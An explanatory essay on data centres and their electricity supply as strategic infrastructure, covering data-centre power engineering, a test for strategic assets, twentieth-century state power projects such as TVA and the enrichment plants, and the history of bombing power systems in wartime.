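# Data centres and power generation as strategic infrastructure

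## What are data centres, and what makes infrastructure strategic?

A data centre is a building or campus of networked computers with its own power supply, cooling and security. Banks, hospitals, ministries and armed forces run their software in data centres, and technology companies now build far larger ones to create and operate artificial intelligence (AI) models. According to *AI data centers*, a database that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and permits, the biggest use as much power as a small city and go from empty land to operation in under two years. Governments have begun to treat data centres and their electricity supply as strategic assets, much as they came to treat power plants in the twentieth century. Whether they are right depends partly on what a data centre physically needs and partly on the meaning of "strategic", a word officials often use without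 defining it.

### From the power plant to the chip

Servers, the computers that process and store data, use on average about 60% of a data centre's electricity, according to *Energy demand from AI* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Storage systems use about 5%, and the equipment that connects the machines uses up to 5%. Cooling uses from 7% at an efficient site to more than 30% at an inefficient one. The efficient sites tend to belong to hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large data centres and rent out computing. A hyperscaler divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones. Each zone is one or more data centres that the company keeps separate from the rest, so that a failure in one zone does not stop the others.

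An AI data centre differs from other data centres in its use of AI chips, processors for the parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Computing capacity, or "compute", is the amount of calculation that a company's or a country's chips can do in a given time. Engineers pack the chips into racks, cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator, and wire them so closely that they work as a single computer. As racks have become denser, each one has drawn more power. According to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), a rack of the chips that Nvidia, the leading maker, introduced in 2020 drew about 13 kilowatts (kW). A rack of its Blackwell chips draws 130 kW, and the Rubin designs that follow should reach 600 kW.

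Electricity reaches those chips through a series of voltage reductions. Power plants feed long-distance lines at more than 100,000 volts, and the site draws on this network through its grid connection, meaning the lines, the substations and the permission to use them. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the route in a typical design. The utility delivers power at 13,800 volts, and an on-site substation lowers the voltage. Switchgear (the switches and circuit breakers) then passes the current through battery units and distribution units to the racks. Converters close to the processor finally lower the voltage to between 0.8 and 1.2 volts.

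The stages follow from the fact that power equals voltage times current. High voltage moves a given amount of power with a small current, and a small current wastes less energy as heat in the cable. But a processor works at about one volt, so a 1,000-watt chip draws roughly 1,000 amperes over the last few centimetres. Designers therefore keep the voltage high as far along the path to the chip as they can. The IEA notes that going from 400 to 800 volts inside the building lets a copper cable a quarter of the size carry the same power. Each stage needs its own transformer or converter, so a data centre depends on specialised electrical equipment as well as chips.

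If the grid fails, batteries in the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) take over first. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that backup generators, traditionally diesel, then start within seconds. Operators rarely use the batteries or the generators.

Almost all the power that enters a chip leaves it as heat. The IEA compares the heat output of one AI rack to that of 30 gas boilers, and operators increasingly pipe liquid to the racks because it carries much more heat than air. Engineers measure the energy used for cooling and other overhead with power usage effectiveness, the site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. The best large sites have ratios of 1.1 to 1.2, and older ones 1.5 to 1.7. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) similarly puts computing at up to 90% of a site's load, the demand it places on the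 grid. When companies announce a site's capacity, they do not always make clear whether they mean its total power or the power available for computing. At a ratio of 1.2, a site that draws one gigawatt has about 830 megawatts (MW) for computing.

### Training and inference

AI companies use computing capacity to train models on very large datasets and to run the trained models to answer queries, which is called inference. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) says that both can be computationally intense, but that training strains the power system more.

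AI training is difficult to supply with power because tens of thousands of chips calculate together, pause together to exchange results, and start again. Jensen and colleagues describe a job on 50,000 GPUs that might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, with the drop taking milliseconds. The "steady power" that AI is usually said to need is therefore a steady supply, which must hold a constant voltage and be ready for the peak at every moment, even though the demand fluctuates. Since the chips work in lockstep, a power failure that reaches only some of them can also stall the whole job.

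Inference also needs a dependable power supply, because customers are waiting for the results. It now uses most of the energy, and the IEA reports that the balance has shifted decisively from training to inference. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, may also flatten the daily pattern of demand, because they keep working when their users are away.

### Power and energy

Power is a rate and energy is an amount. A gigawatt (GW), about the output of one large nuclear reactor, measures power. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy. To get from one to the other, multiply by time:

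1 GW × 8,760 hours in a year = 8,760 GWh = 8.76 TWh

A 1 GW site running at full capacity all year would use 8.76 TWh of electricity. Real sites use less because they run below full capacity. The IEA's figure of 485 TWh for all the world's data centres in 2025 is equivalent to an average draw of about 55 GW. Planners need to know both peak power, which determines how many lines and plants they must build, and energy, which determines how much fuel the plants burn.

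Household comparisons need care for the same reason. The IEA equates a 100 MW data centre with the annual consumption of 100,000 households, an average of 1 kW each. It also equates the coming 600 kW rack with the peak demand of 65 households, about 9 kW each. Both comparisons are sound, but the first uses average demand and the second uses peak demand. A household with the oven and heating on briefly draws many times its yearly average, whereas a rack can stay in heavy use day and night. The table uses the yearly average throughout.

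| Scale | Power | Energy in a year at full use | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Blackwell rack | 130 kW | 1.1 GWh | 130 households |
| One 600 kW rack | 600 kW | 5.3 GWh | 600 households |
| Traditional data centre | 10–25 MW | 0.09–0.22 TWh | 10,000–25,000 households |
| Large AI data centre | 100 MW | 0.88 TWh | 100,000 households |
| Gigawatt campus | 1 GW | 8.76 TWh | One large nuclear reactor, or a million households |

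Gigawatt data centre campuses already exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest site in November 2026 as an Amazon campus that serves the AI company Anthropic, with a capacity of about 1,037 MW. This figure covers only the computing equipment, so the whole campus can draw more. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

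Text queries alone would be unlikely to use all the electricity that a one-gigawatt campus can draw. The IEA considers 10 billion queries a day, comparable to all the world's internet searches, at a generous 1 watt-hour each. These would use roughly 3.6 TWh a year, less than half of what the campus could use. The companies that publish their energy use per query have not published how they will divide their planned capacity among training, video, agents and other work, which makes it hard to judge how important that capacity is.

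### A test for "strategic"

The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe have proposed a definition that an analyst can actually apply. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, multiply three factors:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. Because of it, companies or single branches of the armed forces will not give the asset the attention that the country as a whole would want. Nationalization here means the degree to which the externality helps or hurts one nation and not its rivals, and does not refer to state ownership.

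Because the three factors are multiplied, an asset that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but most nations can easily make or buy them, so they have no strategic externality. Published basic science has a large externality because no company captures all the benefits, but rivals can read the same journals. Aircraft engines score above zero on all three factors.

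Ding and Dafoe describe three ways the externality can arise. The cumulative logic applies when high costs and long experience protect whoever is ahead, as with aircraft engines, and private investors are slow to pay to enter the market. The infrastructure logic applies when an asset benefits the rest of the economy or the armed forces by more than its owner can charge for, as railways did in the nineteenth century. The dependency logic applies when a country needs something that has few other suppliers and few substitutes. Germany was in that position in the First World War, when the British blockade cut it off from Chilean nitrates, a raw material for explosives.

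Oil fits all three logics, so Ding and Dafoe treat it as the model case. A few large firms dominated the industry, oil made whole economies and navies more capable, and a hostile power could cut it off. Japan depended on the United States for 80% of its oil when the Americans imposed an embargo in 1941. The logics can also conflict. When Winston Churchill considered converting the British navy from coal to oil, he had to weigh faster, longer-range ships against reliance on distant suppliers when Britain had plenty of its own coal.

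The formula has no units, and two analysts could score the same asset quite differently. It works better as a way to rule out assets that are called strategic too loosely. In 1986 the US Department of Commerce reported a trade deficit in "high-tech" industries, a category that included scales and cash registers, and the US government responded by setting up councils and commissions.

Data centres pass the filter less easily than their advocates suggest. *Powering Innovation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, likens compute to electricity in the twentieth century and argues that private developers do not capture all the benefits of what they build. This is the right kind of argument, but the largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to the IEA, which makes it hard to argue that the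 industry invests too little. The externality is easier to find in where the companies build and who could shut the sites down, because a developer looking for cheap land and a quick grid connection has little reason to weigh national security. Location and control also matter for the nationalization factor. Cloud services and their benefits cross borders, but CSIS argues that domestic sites keep important AI capabilities under US jurisdiction. Other governments use the term "sovereign compute" for capacity that a state can count on because of where it is, who owns it or whose law governs it.

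### Replacement and denial

Ding and Dafoe's test for strategic assets is designed to identify where state attention would gain a country wealth and power relative to its rivals. They list electricity as strategic for the industrial great powers only between 1890 and 1920, though a country that lost its electricity in 1940, or today, would still be in grave trouble. Someone planning for a crisis also needs to know how long an asset would take to replace and whether an opponent can deny the country its use. Ding and Dafoe's dependency logic covers part of this, mainly for goods that a country buys continually.

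An obscure product can become an urgent problem if replacing it takes too long. In 1988 the American company Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fibre used in missiles and rockets, announced that it was closing. Substitutes were possible, but approving them would have taken longer than the remaining stock would last, so officials negotiated a deal to keep the company open.

Supplying a data centre with electricity usually takes longer than building it. In *From Grid to Chip*, Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) report that a data centre typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the work on the power grid takes 5 to 10 years. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* reports that transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers often have backlogs of several years. These figures are for new projects. Repairs at a site that already has its permits might go faster, though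 the operator would join the same queue for equipment.

An opponent can deny a country an asset by refusing to sell it, blocking its delivery, switching off a service or destroying it. Computing capacity depends on both a stock of chips and a flow of electricity. A chip embargo stops a country from adding to its stock, but the chips it already has keep running. If their electricity is cut off, those chips stop as soon as the backup supply runs out.

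### Strategic, critical, or a lawful target

Calling infrastructure "strategic" is a policy judgement that a government can make or withdraw as it likes. "Critical infrastructure" is a legal or policy label for systems whose loss would seriously harm a country, and it brings duties or protection for their operators. In the law of armed conflict, a "military objective" is an object that an enemy may attack because it contributes to military action and its loss gives a definite advantage.

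Critical infrastructure, strategic assets and military objectives are separate categories, and belonging to one does not imply belonging to another. A town's waterworks is critical infrastructure, but it gives the country no advantage over a rival. A machine gun in a soldier's hands is a military objective but, on Ding and Dafoe's test, not a strategic asset. The IEA conflates two of the categories when it says that attacks on data centres in conflict zones underscore their role as critical infrastructure. An attack shows that someone thought the building worth hitting, but not that the building is important to the country or that the strike was lawful. Many data centres are dual-use, meaning that they serve civilian and military customers at the same time. Whether such a building is a military objective depends on what it is doing for the armed forces at the time of the attack, regardless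 of how its own government classifies it.

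## How did power plants become strategic assets in the twentieth century?

Ding and Dafoe count electricity as strategic for the great powers only from 1890 to 1920, yet governments built most of their security-related power projects after that. Officials feared that they could not supply a few industries that needed enormous amounts of electricity in one place: nitrate works in the First World War, aluminium smelters in the Second, and uranium plants from 1943 onwards. They seldom feared a general shortage, but a country with ample power for its homes and trams could still lack a site with enough power for a smelter.

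### Explosives and the First World War

Americans used about 25 TWh of electricity in 1912 and 44 TWh in 1917, according to the Census Bureau, and industry's consumption more than doubled in those five years. War orders then further increased demand in a few manufacturing districts, some of which ran short of power in 1917 and 1918. The power companies had little experience asking customers to use less. In *Public Utilities*, a memorandum for the War Industries Board, which coordinated American war production, an official wrote that the companies "never wanted to teach economy to the public" because their business was to increase sales.

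Engineers saw linking neighbouring systems as a remedy, because a company with idle generators could then supply power to one with none to spare. Murray (1921) studied such a network for the US Geological Survey in *A Superpower System for the Region Between Boston and Washington*, but many separate companies continued to control American electricity.

Like Germany, the United States relied on Chilean nitrates, and in 1916 German submarines could cut the sea route. In the National Defense Act of that year, Congress authorised two domestic nitrate plants and a hydroelectric dam to supply the large amount of power they would need. Government engineers chose Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River in Alabama, and started work on Wilson Dam in 1918. The war ended before the plants could begin production. According to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal corporation that later took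 over the site, the government had a stranded asset worth $130 million, and the carmaker Henry Ford offered $5 million for the nitrate plants and the dam's power.

The dam was finished in 1925, nine years after the act. According to the encyclopedia entry *Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA)*, the Republican administrations of the 1920s opposed government-run power and nitrate production, but no buyer made an acceptable offer for the site, and progressive legislators fought to keep it public. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt and Congress made the site the starting point for the TVA, which was to develop the whole river basin.

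### National plans in Russia and Britain

On 7 February 1920 the new Soviet government announced a State Electrification Commission, known by its Russian abbreviation GOELRO, under the Bolshevik engineer Gleb Krzhizhanovsky. Ten months later the commission presented a plan of more than 500 pages for a network of regional power stations, with forecasts of demand to 1930. In *Electrification Campaign*, James von Geldern regards the plan as a precursor of the Five-Year Plans.

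Lenin defended the electrification plan as a way to catch up with stronger rivals. In a speech reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Communism is Soviet Power + Electrification of the Whole Country*, he said "We are weaker than capitalism," both inside Russia and abroad. He argued that the Bolsheviks would be fully victorious only when industry, agriculture and transport were all modern and electrified. He expected electricity to strengthen the state by changing the whole economy, rather than by supporting a particular weapon.

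*State Electrification Plan of Russia* (Vorotnitsky, 2020) finds that engineers had developed and discussed the main ideas of the GOELRO plan before the revolution. According to a Russian centenary article, *Манифест о намерениях (К 100-летию плана ГОЭЛРО)* ("Manifesto of Intentions"), the planners also counted stations whose construction had begun before 1920, and they revised the plan throughout the decade. Its official fulfilment is therefore weak evidence that the plan itself caused the growth.

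Britain had many power stations by 1918, but most were small and few were connected to one another. A government inquiry that year, the Williamson Report, counted at least 600 generators and concluded that customers were paying much more than they would with larger, linked units. According to *Principles for the formulation of policy for the Electricity System*, from the Scottish engineering institution IESIS, an act of 1919 created Electricity Commissioners, but opposition in the House of Lords left them with very little power, and in 1925 the Cabinet asked Lord Weir to re-examine the problem. Weir's committee recommended a national system of main transmission lines, a supply from the most efficient stations and a single standard frequency, according to Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry.

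Parliament adopted the proposals in the Electricity (Supply) Act 1926. A new public corporation, the Central Electricity Board, built and ran the lines. It bought electricity from selected stations and sold it wholesale to local distributors, while the stations kept their existing owners. Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative prime minister, disliked nationalisation but launched what The Independent describes as the biggest peacetime construction project Britain had seen, with 4,000 miles of lines. By 1934 the grid served most parts of the country, according to the Science Museum Group's *Central Electricity Board 1926*.

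Historians disagree about the motive. Leslie Hannah emphasises economic efficiency, as does Thomas Hughes's *Networks of Power* (1983). Coleman's *Security of Supply* (2019) argues that security mattered more, in peace as well as in war, and that the state accepted some inefficiency to protect the supply from sabotage, accidents and air attacks like those Britain first faced in the First World War. The committee's preference for the most efficient stations fits the efficiency explanation better. But the grid's existence is consistent with both explanations, because the same lines let a cheap station replace an expensive one and a working station replace a damaged one. Cases in which officials paid extra for safety are better evidence of a security motive.

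### From dams to aircraft

In the United States, power plants became part of the arms industry largely through aluminium. Smelters make the metal by passing a strong current through molten salts that contain dissolved aluminium oxide, and in the 1940s each ton took roughly 20,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh). By February 1941 the federal government had admitted a severe shortage and called for 423,000 tons a year, according to *Timeline II The War Years*, a chronology of the aluminium industry. The electricity for that target comes to:

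423,000 tons × 20,000 kWh = 8.5 TWh a year, or about 970 MW on average

This is slightly more than TVA's entire capacity in 1940, which was 958 MW.

Time's *TVA in Arms* reported in 1940 that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was already close to its limit, and that its industrial customers, many of them filling war orders, were forcing much of its expansion. That July the defence officials William Knudsen and Edward Stettinius pressed Congress for an emergency $25 million to increase TVA's generating capacity. According to BusinessWeek's *TVA Short on Defense Power?* (1940), they argued that the aircraft programme could not do without the aluminium plant at Alcoa, Tennessee, and that the plant had no other source of power.

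With funding from Congress, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) built seven dams and a steam plant in five years. In early 1942 it employed 28,000 people in engineering and construction. Crews finished Cherokee Dam in 16 months and Douglas Dam in 12 months and 17 days. By 1945 TVA's capacity exceeded 2,200 MW and its annual output had tripled from 4 to 12 TWh, by TVA's own figures. Drumright (2005), in *A River for War, a Watershed to Change*, puts TVA's total output from 1940 to 1945 at 46.7 TWh and finds that 75% of it went to war production.

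The Columbia River in the Pacific Northwest was the other great source of power. Workers had begun Grand Coulee Dam in 1933 as a public works project, and in 1937 the government created the Bonneville Power Administration to sell electricity from Grand Coulee and the smaller Bonneville Dam. During the war, the builders suspended irrigation work and rushed to install generators, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Grand Coulee Dam "The Power of Water"*. Private companies and the federal Defense Plant Corporation built aluminium smelters around the region. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council repeats an estimate that Grand Coulee alone powered the production of aluminium for about a third of America's wartime aircraft.

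The origin of that estimate is unclear. According to more reliable census figures, the primary metals industries, including steel, copper and aluminium, used 17.6 TWh in 1939 and 45 TWh in 1943. Their share of national consumption rose from 11% to 17%, even though other users also consumed more.

River power also made aircraft production depend on the weather. During rearmament for the Korean War, when the Northwest made almost half of American aluminium, the Columbia fell to its lowest level in 20 years. The three big producers had to cut their output there by as much as 10%, as Time's *Short Circuit* reported, and the head of mobilisation, Charles E. Wilson, asked them to plan to move some plant to regions with more power. Bonneville's managers had foreseen the problem, and by 1943 they had settled on upstream storage dams to keep Grand Coulee and Bonneville running all year, according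 to Washington State University's *Impact of World War II*.

### Oak Ridge and Hanford

The atomic bomb project also drew power from the Tennessee and Columbia river systems. A bomb needs either uranium-235, which enrichment plants separate from the much more common uranium-238, or plutonium, which reactors produce. The army enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and made plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State. In 1945 the War Department disclosed that the Tennessee Valley Authority's abundant power had been the major factor in choosing Oak Ridge.

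How much power Oak Ridge used became the subject of a durable myth. Kenneth Nichols, the engineer officer in charge of the Manhattan District, wrote in 1987 that the site had consumed one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States, and a Department of Energy history repeated the figure. Cameron Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, went back to the records. In August 1945, the peak month, Oak Ridge used about 200 million kWh, while the country was generating an average of 22,700 million kWh a month:

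200 ÷ 22,700 = 0.9%

Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of TVA. The transmission equipment at Oak Ridge could deliver 310 MW, about an eighth of TVA's 2,507 MW capacity at the end of the war. The correction makes Oak Ridge look small relative to the national power supply, but the choice of site depended on the regional supply. No private customer would have expected to find 300 MW of spare power in a rural valley.

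Most of the electricity went to Y-12, a plant that separated uranium with powerful electromagnets. From November 1943 to July 1945 it used just over 1.6 TWh, about 100 times the energy that the Hiroshima bomb released.

The Bonneville Power Administration set aside the output of two of Grand Coulee's eight generators for Hanford, which it called the "mystery load", according to Stanford University's *Energy & the West*. The dam could supply 20,000 kilovolt-amperes (at most 20 MW) immediately and all the site's needs by September 1943. General Leslie Groves, who directed the atomic bomb project, considered this lucky.

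### The enrichment plants of the 1950s

The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 and the Korean War led the United States to expand uranium enrichment far beyond its Second World War scale. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the weapons plants, relied on gaseous diffusion. In this process, compressors push a uranium gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules pass slightly more easily. Each barrier enriches the gas only slightly, so the gas must pass through a long series of them, and the compressors run day and night.

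The AEC added two diffusion plants to the one at Oak Ridge. TVA built the coal-fired Shawnee power station near the first, at Paducah in Kentucky, to supply it. TVA authorised the first four units in January 1951, had one running by April 1953 and completed all ten in 1956. The Department of Energy says Paducah's switchyards could handle up to 3,000 MW. The clean-up operation there now uses about 12 MW.

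The second plant went to a site near Portsmouth, Ohio. The Department of Energy's official history, *The Role of the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Cold War History* (2017), puts electricity first among the criteria for the search. Officials also wanted "security through dispersion", meaning at least 150 miles from both Oak Ridge and Paducah. Of seven candidate areas, only the three in the Ohio River Valley had enough power to start the plant before its own power stations were ready. Local politics decided among those three. Business and civic groups in Louisville protested, labour disputes near Cincinnati worried the AEC, and Portsmouth's unions and churches wanted the plant.

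Portsmouth needed more electricity than any customer had ever bought in a single block, so fifteen private utilities founded a joint company, the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC), on 1 October 1952. Two weeks later OVEC signed a 25-year contract to deliver 1,800 MW continuously, an amount raised to 1,950 MW in 1956. It built two coal-fired stations, Kyger Creek in Ohio and Clifty Creek in Indiana, with a combined capacity of about 2,350 MW. They were the largest that private industry had ever built, and both began operating in 1955. Until then, one of the founding utilities supplied power for construction over hastily built lines. The stations and 776 circuit miles of high-voltage line cost about $385 million.

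The contract continued after Portsmouth switched in the 1960s from producing bomb material to producing fuel for commercial reactors and naval submarines. The government ended the contract in 2003, and the utilities that own OVEC took over its entire output under an arrangement that now runs to 2040.

The census figures show how quickly the enrichment load grew and then shrank as a share of the total.

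| Use | Year | Electricity (TWh) | Share of US use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary metals | 1939 | 17.6 | 10.8% |
| Primary metals | 1943 | 45.0 | 16.6% |
| Atomic energy sites | 1945 | 3.1 | 1.1% |
| Atomic energy sites | 1950 | 3.8 | 1.0% |
| Atomic energy sites | 1953 | 14.7 | 2.8% |
| Atomic energy sites | 1956 | 60.7 | 8.8% |
| Atomic energy sites | 1970 | 19.7 | 1.2% |

The atomic sites drew an average of about 6.9 GW at their peak in 1956. Census figures imply that they used 8.2% of the country's electricity in 1957, while the historian Richard Rhodes, quoted in the reader's notes *Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun*, puts the share at 6.7%. The census counts electricity that the AEC generated for itself, which may explain some of the gap. On either figure, enrichment took a far larger share of the country's electricity in the 1950s than the wartime bomb project had.

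### How governments secured the power

Public ownership took several forms. TVA owned dams and power stations, while Britain's Central Electricity Board owned the lines and left generation to others. The Defense Plant Corporation built smelters that used the electricity. It spread them around the Northwest so that several communities would benefit and the government could sell them after the war. Public money was especially useful where private investors had reason to fear that demand would disappear in peacetime, as it had at Muscle Shoals.

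The OVEC contract dealt with the same fear without public ownership of the stations. The government promised to buy power for 25 years, which gave the utilities a reason to build for a single customer. The utilities also signed a separate agreement among themselves in 1953 that let them buy whatever power the AEC did not use, so the stations had another outlet if enrichment slowed.

Linking regional grids could save equipment as well as improve reliability. In California and the neighbouring states, the War Production Board, which controlled American industrial production from 1942, arranged for the utilities to operate as one system. The utilities could then postpone 715 MW of new generating capacity, about three-quarters of the Tennessee Valley Authority's capacity in 1940, and leave the metal and labour that building it would have required for other uses.

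The War Production Board's control over materials also gave it a say in who could connect. Hanford needed more than fifty miles of 230,000-volt line when copper was scarce, and it had to wait for wire despite being a project of the highest importance. In a memoir excerpted in Isegoria's *Because of the copper shortage, the War Production Board suggested aluminum cables* (2025), Groves complained that the Board favoured aluminium cables and took until July 1943 to settle the question. At an aluminium mill near Spokane, Bonneville's engineers got around the shortage with conductors made of silver borrowed from the US Treasury, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Spokane man's dad designed silver connection for power lines*.

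Americans seem to have escaped general electricity rationing during the Second World War. *Electrical Power*, a short web history, attributes this to how fast the industry expanded, and census figures show that national use rose by 74% between 1939 and 1944. But the government had already restricted the copper, generators and new connections that extra consumption would have required. Compulsory rationing came to Northern California in peacetime, in 1948, after demand grew faster than the utilities had expected. The authorities aimed to cut use by 20%.

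### Planned for defence, or justified by it?

It is still an open question whether Americans built their public power systems for defence or found the defence argument later, partly because the agencies have told much of the story themselves. TVA's *Power to Win* points out that the authority's founding act required it to provide for the national defence. The Army Corps of Engineers' *Wilson Lock and Dam* records that Congress first authorised the dam at Muscle Shoals for that purpose.

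The evidence from the 1930s mostly supports the sceptics, who doubt that the New Deal power projects were planned for war. Roosevelt wanted TVA to control floods, improve navigation and sell cheap electricity. Grand Coulee began as a Depression project, and its sponsors had to answer doubts about whether the Northwest needed so much power until the war ended those doubts. The Bonneville Power Administration began as a temporary agency during what its *Corridors of Power* calls the "Power War", a long political fight over whether public bodies or private companies should control electricity. The power shortage of 1940, which embarrassed supporters of the New Deal, is also evidence against a plan for war, because an agency that had been preparing to arm the country would be unlikely to have run out of power before the country joined the fighting.

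Drumright adds that the war also helped TVA by protecting it from opponents in Congress who wanted to restrict or abolish it, and by letting it complete most of its original programme. The order of events is much clearer in the 1950s, when the AEC knew how much electricity its enrichment plants would consume and arranged for power stations to supply them. Politics still influenced the choice of sites. TVA attributes Shawnee's location largely to the influence of the vice president, Alben Barkley, a Kentuckian.

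The dams of the 1930s helped the war effort, whatever their builders intended. By 1941 the government had rivers under development, experienced crews and transmission lines that it could extend. That experience must have helped the Tennessee Valley Authority finish Douglas Dam in just over a year. At Muscle Shoals, where the government began with an undeveloped river and lost its sense of urgency after the 1918 armistice, the first dam was not finished until 1925.

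## What happened when power systems were attacked in war?

American air officers had spent several years working out how to destroy a power system by the time the Tennessee Valley Authority began its wartime dams. Instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School, where the army taught air strategy in the 1930s, held that industries in a modern economy depended on one another so heavily that bombers could bring down the whole economy by hitting a few points. They often used electricity as an example. Griffith (1994), in *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems*, describes how the instructors worked through a hypothetical attack on New York and expected the people of a blacked-out city to prefer peace on the enemy's terms.

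### The plan of 1941

On 9 July 1941 President Roosevelt told the War Department to estimate what it would need to produce for a war against Germany, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Prescient Planners of AWPD-1* (2011). Four former instructors from the Air Corps Tactical School wrote the air force's part, AWPD-1, that August. Officially it was a production forecast, but they used it to argue that bombers could defeat Germany. They wanted more than 63,000 aircraft, according to the same article, and expected to destroy 154 targets within six months of starting full operations.

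The planners ranked electric power first among the target systems, after the preliminary task of winning control of the air. They reasoned that German factories could not make aircraft, ships, aluminium, synthetic rubber or guns without electricity. They also hoped to affect civilians by stopping textile mills, because Germans were short of warm clothing, and by disrupting cold storage and city transport.

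A year later, the revised plan of 1942 moved power down to fourth place, and a committee of civilian and military analysts then put it thirteenth. The main reason was that the Allies now intended to invade. Commanders wanted bombing to weaken the forces that the invaders would meet, and the loss of a power station might take months to affect the front. The analysts also believed that Germany had 15 to 20% more capacity than it needed and could quickly move power from one region to another. German bombing of British power stations had achieved little, and the analysts doubted that such plants were as vulnerable as the school had taught. Britain's national grid may partly explain why the German bombing had so little effect.

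The Allies therefore never attacked Germany's power system systematically. The German air force had bombed power stations in Warsaw in 1939 to hasten the city's surrender, and in June 1943 it began to prepare Operation Eisenhammer ("Iron Hammer"), an attack on the concentrated power plants that supplied Soviet war factories. It lacked long-range bombers and adequate munitions, and the Red Army overran the airfields before the operation could start.

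### What the Bombing Survey found

In November 1944 Roosevelt set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey to assess what the bombing had achieved. Its investigators concluded that the analysts had misjudged the German grid. Neighbouring districts could exchange only about 10% of the larger district's capacity, as Hansell (1986) explains in *The German Electric Power Complex as a Target System*. Germany had also used up its reserve capacity. Engineers could no longer shut generators down for maintenance, and Germany never finished ten large plants it had begun in 1941. By 1944 many vital industries received 30% less power than they needed.

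The Survey judged in its summary report that destroying power plants and substations would have had "serious effects on Germany's war production". Hansell adds that it would also have been catastrophic for the civilian economy. He was defending a plan he had helped write in 1941, but German officials had shared his opinion. Secret minutes record their fear that the Allies would discover how exposed the power system was.

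The Survey's economists were less sure and thought the Germans had probably overestimated the danger. In November 1943 a power cut equal to 8% of peak demand reduced synthetic nitrogen production by 12.5% and steel production by 20%. Griffith notes that there is no evidence it affected finished weapons, since factories could draw on their stocks. Large industrial plants also had their own generators, which made up 42% of national capacity in 1939, so losing half the public supply would have reduced the total by a little over a quarter. Because most factories worked a single shift, managers could have spread the remaining electricity over more hours.

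The German case is therefore a counterfactual that is hard to settle. The Survey attributed the collapse of the German economy mainly to the bombing of railways and canals, which stopped coal from moving. About 80% of German power plants burned coal, so the transport campaign must have threatened the electricity supply too.

For Japan, by contrast, the Survey approved of the decision not to attack the power system. The country drew most of its electricity from many small hydroelectric plants. But the Survey complained that wartime analysts had barely considered the few coal-fired stations that Japan relied on in the dry season.

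Griffith argues that American planners then oversimplified the Survey's finding that electricity mattered to German arms production, concluding that power systems were worth attacking in any war.

### Korea and Vietnam

The United States attacked North Korea's power stations in 1952, after months of bombing roads and railways had failed to produce an armistice. In four days from 23 June, American aircraft destroyed 11 of 13 generating plants at the country's hydroelectric dams. Small workshops, irrigation pumps and rice mills stopped. The attacks also reduced the power supply to Manchuria, in north-east China, which imported electricity from Suiho, the largest plant. Manchuria lost 23% of the electricity it required that year, and 30 of its 51 important industries missed their production targets.

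The raids on North Korea's power plants barely affected its army, which got most of its supplies from the Soviet Union and China. Both countries also sent technicians to repair the plants. The raids did cause trouble among the allies. In Britain, the press and the Labour Party feared that they would end the peace talks, while members of the US Congress were angry that the air force had not attacked the plants earlier.

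North Vietnam had even less generating capacity to lose. In December 1972, before the last American bombing campaign, it had 115 MW in operation, roughly what one large AI data centre draws today. American aircraft had first attacked the system in earnest in 1967. The government gave priority users about 2,000 portable generators and five underground diesel stations, and factories went back to hand tools. By 1968 Soviet and Chinese aid had reached $1.6 billion. The Central Intelligence Agency concluded that the bombing had reduced industrial production but not North Vietnam's ability to continue the war. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told President Johnson that electric lights were "in no sense essential to the Communist war effort".

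Hanoi signed a peace agreement the month after the raids of December 1972, so their effect is harder to dismiss. But only 12% of the air force's bombing sorties in that campaign were against power stations, and Griffith considers the influence of those sorties on the agreement unclear.

### Iraq and Serbia

In 1991 Iraq had a modern grid with 9,500 MW of capacity, almost twice its peak demand. Attacks by the American-led coalition cut that capacity to less than 300 MW. The coalition's planners wanted to disable radar and communications and paralyse the leadership in Baghdad, rather than slow arms production, so Iraq is the most direct test of whether armed forces depend on the public electricity supply.

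Evidence on the blackout's effects conflicts. Richard Davis, in a history excerpted by the Danish Peace Academy, writes that it forced Iraq's air defences onto backup generators, and that planners expected the generators' uneven output to disrupt sensitive electronics. He adds that the blackout hampered the daily work of government. Griffith thought it had less effect, partly because of what he saw as a prisoner. Iraqi forses shot down his aircraft on 19 January 1991 and held him for six weeks. Most of the buildings he saw in Baghdad were dark, but the military intelligence directorate had light, heating and a working kitchen, and another intelligence headquarters had a working lift, which he rode down to his cell.

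Two buildings are a small sample, and neither was a radar station. Both men could be right if generators kept headquarters open but the air defences worked less well in the first days of the war.

Iraqi civilians had far less protection. Hospitals lost power, water purification broke down, and damaged sewage systems contaminated the water supply. William Arkin of Greenpeace used a figure of 70,000 deaths from these indirect effects. Griffith thinks this is much too high, and notes that it implies a death rate almost 20 times that from dysentery and typhoid in Japanese cities in 1944. The comparison is poor because the sustained bombing of Japan began only in November of that year. His better objection is that the estimate did not account for the return of electricity by the summer of 1991.

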